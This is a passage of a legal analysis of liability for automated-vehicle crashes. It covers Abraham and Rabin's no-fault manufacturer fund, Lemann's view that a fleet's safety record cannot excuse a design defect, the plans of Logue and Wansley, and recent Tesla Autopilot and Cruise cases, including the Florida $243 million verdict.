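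The fund would not pay for property damage, which people can insure separately. It also would not pay for injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install software updates or maintain the vehicle, but the fund would have to prove the negligence. If a taxi or rental company had neglected the vehicle, an injured passenger could presumably still sue the company.

The fund would pay an injured person's medical expenses without limit, apart from small deductibles and co-payments, and up to $1 million for lost wages. A schedule would set payments of up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from specified permanent or long-term injuries. The family of someone who died could receive up to $1 million. Buyers of the vehicles could pay extra for higher limits. Abraham and Rabin say none of these amounts is fixed.

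In return, injured people would lose the right to sue the manufacturer or its parts suppliers, even over ordinary failures such as failed brakes. They could still seek punitive damages for egregious conduct where state law allowed it. They could also sue outsiders who contributed to the crash, such as a hacker, a vandal who dropped something from a bridge, or an authority responsible for a badly designed road.

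At first, manufacturers would contribute according to their market share. Once the fund had enough data, each company's charge would depend on how often its vehicles injured people and how badly. Claims would go through the vehicle owner's insurer, much as American homeowners claim on federal flood insurance through private companies. An administrative judge would decide disputes, usually on documents alone, and a federal court could overturn the decision only on narrow grounds.

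Crashes between automated and conventional vehicles are harder to fit into the scheme. Abraham and Rabin would pay people in the automated vehicle from the fund and prefer to abolish their negligence claims against the other driver. For people in the conventional vehicle they discuss three possibilities:

- keeping their present tort claims
- giving them access to the fund in place of those claims
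- making owners of conventional vehicles buy insurance against such injuries

Abraham and Rabin make no firm choice, though their replies to objections favour access to the fund. The most serious objection is that a drunk driver who hit an automated vehicle might collect from its maker. They suggest refusing payment when the driver's negligence was egregious and the automated vehicle played only a minimal part in the crash.

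### The threshold and the present fleet

Activating MER would take far more vehicles than even the largest driverless fleet has. Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles at the end of November 2026, when it recalled all of them, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The United States has more than 250 million registered vehicles, so the threshold is above 60 million, more than 13,000 times Waymo's fleet. One forecast that Abraham and Rabin cited put adoption of high-level automation by 2045 at 24.8 to 87.2 percent. On the low estimate, MER would not have started by then.

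Counting registered vehicles also understates the role of taxis, which are on the road for much of the day. If each driverless taxi travelled five times as far in a year as a conventional car, they would account for 25 percent of all miles when they made up only 6.25 percent of vehicles. At 25 percent of vehicles, they would account for 62.5 percent of miles. A threshold based on miles would follow their share of crashes more closely.

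Calo doubted the assumption that individuals would own and insure these vehicles, and expected technology companies or cities to own fleets of them. Abraham and Rabin replied in *The Future is Almost Here* (2019) that it makes no difference who owns the vehicles. If companies like Google or Uber became the dominant makers, they would finance the fund instead of Ford or Toyota. Waiting would also favor products liability, which will govern these crashes unless Congress replaces it.

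Ownership could matter more than that reply suggests. Suppose one company designs the driving software, owns the taxis and fails to install an update. If the failure counts as the owner's negligence, the fund doesn't pay and the passenger may sue. If it counts as part of the manufacturer's design work, the fund pays and the passenger can't sue. Lawyers would have reason to argue over the classification, which is the sort of dispute Abraham and Rabin want to eliminate.

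### Payment without a finding of wrong

Abraham and Rabin's chainsaw example shows that they agree with Lemann that a fleet's good safety record should not excuse its maker. They disagree with him about whether the victim should have to show that the maker did anything wrong.

Lemann's objection to MER is an inference, because the abstract of his 2019 article does not mention it. His case for liability depends on the maker having wronged the injured person, and someone paid by a fund that does not identify a defect would not learn whether that happened.

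Many victims would still receive more money from the fund. Suppose a cyclist with a permanent injury has $200,000 in medical bills and $300,000 in lost wages, and a jury would add $600,000 for pain and suffering. The fund would pay up to $1 million, less small co-payments. The cyclist would get nothing from an unsuccessful lawsuit. A successful one would bring $1.1 million, of which the cyclist would keep about $733,000 after a lawyer's one-third fee, and less after paying for experts.

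A high earner could do worse under the fund than by suing. If the same cyclist were a surgeon who lost $5 million in wages, the fund would pay at most $1.7 million without extra cover, while a successful lawsuit would leave nearly $3.9 million after the lawyer's fee. The surgeon would get more on average by suing if the chance of winning was above about 44 percent.

The limits could also weaken makers' incentive to prevent deaths. Abraham and Rabin argue that MER could give makers a stronger incentive to improve safety than tort does, because they would pay for every injury, including those no one could trace to a defect. For a death, though, the main payment would be at most $1 million. Suppose a design change would cost $3 million for each death it prevented. If a jury valued a death at $10 million, the software would be defective without the change, but a maker that expected to save only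 $1 million in fund payments would have little reason to adopt it. Abraham and Rabin themselves fear that a company facing many design suits would choose MER to save money, which assumes that the fund can cost less than the claims it replaces. Congress could reduce this problem by raising the limits.

Lemann's idea of redress includes more than money. MER would weaken the connection between wrongdoer and victim, which matters on a corrective-justice view such as Huberman's. This would be especially true in its first years, when a careful manufacturer and a careless one with the same market share would pay the same amount. MER's exception for punitive damages would preserve a public judgment only in egregious cases, and most design defects are not egregious.

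But tort often fails to provide that judgment too. Because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, no jury decided whether its software was defective. Products liability does reliably let an injured person accuse the maker and demand its records. If a statute removes that chance, a victim of an obvious defect suffers a real loss, but for a victim who could never afford the experts, the chance is worth much less than a certain payment.

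Under workers' compensation, employees made the same exchange more than a century ago, giving up most suits against their employers for payment without proof of fault. In 1917 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's version, reasoning that although a worker could no longer recover as much, he was entitled to "moderate compensation in all cases of injury". For lasting injuries, Abraham and Rabin propose substantially more generous payments than the lump sums in those schemes. The comparison fits pedestrians less well. Abraham and Rabin say workers' compensation arose when the interests of labour and management came together, but pedestrians at risk from driverless taxis have no comparable organisation to bargain for them.

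### Weather, roads and networks

Ellen Bublick, a torts scholar who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell in July 2018, admired its practicality but questioned how new it was. Rabin had written in 1996 about enterprise liability, the theory that a business should bear the cost of accidents it produces because it can spread that cost and is better placed than victims to prevent them. Bublick thought MER applied this theory to a new product, and that its supporters would have to defend the theory more generally.

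Her main difficulty was causation, since someone would still have to decide whether the vehicle caused a crash. Rain, snow and bad road design can cause crashes even without a driver, and vehicles that communicate with each other or with the road can fail because of someone else's equipment. She gave the example of thieves stripping valuable metal from a smart roadway.

The MER rules resolve much of this for the victim. A taxi that skids on ice is in operation, so its passenger can claim without separating the effect of the ice from that of the software. If another vehicle's communication system fails, each maker is still responsible for injuries to the people in its own vehicle. Abraham and Rabin accept that the maker may have been unable to prevent the crash, but they want it to have a reason to look for ways to prevent others like it. If a road or its digital equipment contributed, the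 victim may also have an ordinary tort claim, although government immunity may block it. Abraham and Rabin also mention the fund's own right of recovery, which suggests that the fund could pay the victim first and then seek the money from the road authority.

These rules leave the question of fairness open. A company can program its taxis to slow down or stay parked in heavy snow, so charging it for crashes in snow has some justification. It can do much less about a badly designed junction, and a city protected by immunity would not have to pay. Bublick is right that charging the company for those crashes needs a general defence of enterprise liability, because nothing about driving software explains why a carmaker should pay for a city's mistake.

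She also raised the possibility of fining companies for each design failure, such as running a red light, instead of charging them for each injury. Waymo's recall shows the appeal of that approach, because under MER a taxi that ignored a police officer's signal would cost its maker nothing unless someone was hurt.

### Logue's plan for every new car

In an article for the Cato Institute, University of Michigan law professor Kyle Logue proposed extending enterprise liability to vehicles with human drivers. Manufacturers would pay for crashes arising from the use of any car sold after the law took effect, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. Unlike MER, his plan would cover property damage, but it would probably pay nothing for pain and suffering.

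Logue doubts that courts can weigh the costs and benefits of safety features accurately, or that drivers know enough tort law to respond to it. He notes that car prices now leave out much of the cost of crashes because health insurers and taxpayers bear it, and his plan would add that cost to the price. Carmakers could then work with motor insurers, which can track speeding and hard braking and adjust premiums to reward safer driving.

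Logue's plan would give automated vehicles a price advantage if they were safer. Suppose that each injury crash costs $50,000 and that, over the same distance, conventional cars have 100 such crashes and automated vehicles have 20. Under Logue's plan, the makers of conventional cars would owe $5 million and the makers of automated vehicles $1 million. MER would also charge the makers of automated vehicles $1 million, but it would charge the makers of conventional cars nothing comparable. Abraham and Rabin doubt that the charge would deter development, but they suggest a temporary tax credit for buyers if the fund also pays people in conventional vehicles.

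In both schemes, a manufacturer's aggregate safety record affects only how much it pays. A company with fewer or less serious crashes would pay less, but its good record would never defeat an injured person's claim. Lemann's objection to letting the record decide a defect case therefore does not apply to using it to set payments. He would have more trouble with Logue's treatment of conventional cars, because Logue would charge the manufacturer even when only the driver made a mistake.

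Logue called his plan a rough outline. He did not settle whether older cars would remain exempt, how many years a manufacturer would stay responsible for each vehicle, or how poorer families would afford the higher prices. If older cars remained exempt, they would become cheaper relative to new ones, and some drivers might keep them longer. That could delay the spread of the safer vehicles the plan is meant to encourage.

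### The cyclist's payment from the fund

Under MER, the cyclist hit by the driverless taxi would receive the same benefits in versions A and B. The cyclist's lawyer would not need to find an alternative design, and the fleet's 80 avoided crashes would not affect the claim. The fund would pay for medical treatment and lost wages, plus a scheduled sum for a lasting injury, but not for the damaged bicycle.

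In version A, the cyclist would give up an ordinary design claim that Lemann would allow. The maker knew of an affordable change and did not make it, so the cyclist might still seek punitive damages if state law treated that failure as serious enough. In version B, the cyclist would gain a payment that the defect test denies. Once each maker's charges depended on its record, either crash could raise its contribution, but only in version A did the maker already know how to make a change that would have avoided the expense.

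## Who has cited or answered Lemann, and what recent cases show

Abraham and Rabin's article appeared before Lemann's, and the main articles by Geistfeld and Smith appeared even earlier, so none of these could be a reply to his. No extended reply to Lemann is known.

The one confirmed citation of Lemann's article is in a footnote to Robertson's 2024 article on partial autonomy. Robertson names four people who died in crashes involving semi-autonomous technology and cites Lemann for the facts of one death, that of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a tractor-trailer. Robertson takes no position there on aggregate safety or the scope problem. Other scholars may discuss Lemann in their footnotes, but this citation is not evidence that his argument has persuaded or provoked anyone.

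Wansley's later proposal, in *The End of Accidents* (2021), conflicts with Lemann's view more sharply than MER does. It would make autonomous-vehicle companies pay for every crash in which their vehicles touch another vehicle, a person or property, regardless of fault, cause or the victim's own carelessness. Wansley argues that a company bearing the cost of every preventable crash will make every safety investment that is worth its price.

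The taxi company would therefore pay the cyclist in both versions of the hypothetical crash. It would also pay a cyclist who rode into the back of a properly stopped taxi, though that cyclist would get nothing under MER. Neither Wansley nor Lemann would let a good fleet record defeat a claim. But Lemann would ask what wrong the company had done to the cyclist who hit the stopped taxi, while Wansley's rule would make the company liable whether or not it had done any.

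Lemann's later comments have mostly been about Tesla crashes. In June 2026 he was planning an article on *Benavides v. Tesla*, the most important of these cases.

### The Florida verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system at the time. On a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, he dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

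Lemann described the case shortly before trial in *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), a post for the Marquette faculty blog. The federal trial court had ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective in two ways.

The first concerned where the system would run. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways, but the software let McGee switch it on elsewhere. The second concerned the driver's attention. If a driver ignored its warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs believed a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this too speculative, but the court left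 the question to the jury.

Mary Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, testified that competing systems from GM and Ford monitored drivers' eyes, while Tesla's then required only occasional touches of the steering wheel, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death*.

All of these are modest changes to the same car, the kind of comparison Lemann thinks courts should make. Tesla replied with a much broader claim, that "no car in 2019, and none today, would have prevented this crash", Reuters reported in *$243 Mil. Verdict Against Tesla Sends Chill through Self-Driving Industry* (2025). Even if that was true of every car on the market, it did not rebut the argument about a longer lockout, which would have kept Autopilot off for the rest of McGee's drive.

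Tesla had a better argument about causation. Its lawyer told the jury that people drop their phones in any car, according to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025). If McGee would have bent down even while steering himself, a lockout would not have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' case was stronger if he bent down because he trusted the car to keep driving. Robertson had argued that partial automation encourages such over-reliance and puts drivers in a "double bind", since makers invite them to trust the system and then blame them for doing so.

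On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

In *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Lemann called the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory of defect. He told Reuters it was "a big deal," noting that no court had previously entered a judgment against Tesla over an Autopilot death. He also expected it to make future settlements more expensive for Tesla.

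He also pointed out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver who was 67 percent responsible would have recovered nothing. Two earlier California juries had cleared Tesla, one in a case over a fatal crash whose driver had been drinking. The Florida verdict is therefore better evidence of how bystanders' claims will fare than of how Tesla owners' claims will. The jury also gave the driver a larger share of the responsibility than Robertson's article might suggest, since it predicted that the maker would bear primary liability when a driver's trust proved misplaced.

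### Safety claims as evidence against the maker

Tesla says that its driver assistance makes driving safer, a point that Lemann described as "hotly disputed at trial". The jury heard expert testimony about the company's use of statistics, according to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*. No ruling has surfaced on whether a good overall safety record could defeat the design claim, and the verdict does not settle the question. Jurors could have accepted that Autopilot prevented crashes on average and still decided that a longer lockout would have prevented this one, or they could have distrusted Tesla's figures. The result is consistent with Lemann's thesis, but it does not show that the court adopted it.

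Tesla's safety claims also helped the plaintiffs. The court had allowed them to seek punitive damages, and Lemann expected this to bring into the case Elon Musk's statements that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The plaintiffs also emphasised the history of Autopilot crashes. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), jurors setting punitive damages had to weigh how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how wealthy it was.

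Lemann's argument therefore does not exclude all evidence about a whole fleet. Earlier crashes can show that a maker knew about a fault, even if the crashes its vehicles avoided cannot excuse the fault. The maker's knowledge and the existence of a defect are separate issues, though manufacturers may find this use of the evidence one-sided.

In a California case, the plaintiffs went further. They alleged a defective product and also sued under the state's consumer protection law, arguing that Tesla had misled buyers about what Autopilot could do. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine at about 70 miles per hour. The engine was standing across a lane of Interstate 680 at the scene of an earlier crash. His brother Caleb, a passenger, suffered serious injuries.

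In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the plaintiffs' concealment claim but let a fraudulent misrepresentation claim proceed. He found the name "Autopilot" misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support liability, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Musk had suggested that Autopilot might be better than a human driver. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, so no jury decided whether Musk's statements were false or whether Mendoza relied on them.

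Robertson had recommended fraud and warranty claims against makers that overstate what their systems can do, partly because buyers can sue before anyone is hurt. Such claims do not conflict with Lemann's view, because a company that advertises a safety record may have to defend the record's accuracy whether or not it is relevant to a design defect.

### The appeal and the size of the award

In August 2025 Tesla asked the trial court to overturn the Florida verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation, harm road safety" and lead juries to punish makers of new safety features (Fortune, 2025). The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

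On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, the limit they say Florida law sets. They mainly argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to another Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

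Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides disagree about which compensatory damages count. If only Tesla's share counts, the cap is about $128 million and the company owes about $170 million in all. If the full $129 million counts, the cap is $387 million and the $200 million award stands.

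Either reading would not change the finding of defect or the $42.6 million in compensation. A smaller punitive award would therefore not weaken Lemann's thesis, but a ruling that Autopilot's overall benefits prevented it from being defective would contradict the thesis.

Lemann wrote that the punitive damages "ought to be a wake-up call to Tesla" as it expanded its driverless-taxi business. This is a deterrence argument that has little to do with redress, and he attributes such arguments to scholars who treat liability as a policy tool. He can consistently make it if punishment serves a different purpose from compensation, but he plainly cares about the effects of liability once a jury has found a wrong.

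Tesla's supporters have also sought help from the Florida legislature. Senator Tom Leek's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in specified circumstances. It stalled in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, but legislators could take it up again in a later session.

### The Texas crash

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila inside. The driver, Michael Butler, said the car had been driving itself. Tesla's vice president for AI software replied on X that Butler had pressed the accelerator all the way down and that the car had reached 73 miles per hour.

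Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver four days after the crash, alleging that the driver-assistance system was defectively designed, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026). On July 1 the authorities charged Butler with manslaughter, according to ABC13 Houston's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into home, killing woman* (2026). By mid-July the National Transportation Safety Board had provisionally confirmed that Butler's use of the accelerator overrode the system, but neither its investigation nor NHTSA's was complete.

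Lemann discussed the crash in *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* and returned to it on July 17 in *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026). He thought "overridden" was probably somewhat misleading. McGee, too, had his foot on the accelerator, and evidence at the Florida trial showed that this overrode only the cruise control. Automatic steering, collision warnings and emergency braking stayed on. Lemann was not certain that Tesla's newer system, Full Self Driving (Supervised), worked the same way.

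The Texas family would find it harder than the Florida plaintiffs did to argue that the software should have refused to run where the crash happened, because Tesla designed the newer system for all kinds of road, including Avila's street. The car's failure to react is a closer parallel. In Florida the Tesla detected that it was leaving the drivable area but neither warned McGee nor braked, and Cummings testified that she did not know why. Lemann suggested that the same problem might have recurred in Texas.

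The family could propose software that limits acceleration when the car is heading off the road towards a building. Tesla could answer that drivers sometimes need full power in an emergency and that software may misread what is ahead. Under the risk-utility test, Tesla's overall crash rate would not settle which side was right.

Lemann welcomed the criminal charge, which he believed was the second against a driver for misusing an automated driving system in a crash. McGee had paid a $1,000 fine and settled the civil claim against him for an undisclosed sum. But Lemann left open whether automation or careless driving should be considered the cause of deaths like Avila's.

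He also noted that some scholars regard Level 2 automation as inherently dangerous because people get bored when they only supervise. Treating every Level 2 system as defective for that reason would raise the scope problem again. The Florida plaintiffs did not need to make that argument, since Tesla could have used a longer lockout and still sold Autopilot.

### The missing case on driverless taxis

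The Tesla cases show that a jury can examine particular design choices and hold the maker partly responsible even when the driver was plainly careless, but they leave open how courts will treat a vehicle with no driver. Geistfeld's threshold and MER are meant for vehicles that drive themselves, so the Florida verdict does not test either.

A manufacturer could also owe more if the car had no driver. Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages because McGee was responsible for the rest. If a driverless taxi caused the same injuries and nobody else was at fault, its maker could owe the full $129 million.

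As of September 2022, Elsa Bullard and Tess Godhardt, two lawyers who had reviewed the litigation over autonomous vehicles, had not seen a true design-defect claim progress to the merits, according to Faegre Drinker's *Autonomous Vehicle Product Liability Cases* (2022). Most of the growth in driverless taxis came later, so their observation is only a historical baseline.

An October 2023 crash shows what such a claim might look like. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats Cruise as the proper products liability defendant because the company designed the software that controlled the taxi after the collision. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct that software.

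The paper is a scholar's analysis, not a court ruling, but the design question is narrow enough for the ordinary test for design defects. A jury could compare the original software with the corrected version and ask which injuries the correction would have prevented. The human driver would remain responsible for the first impact, and Cruise's liability would depend on how much additional harm its software caused.
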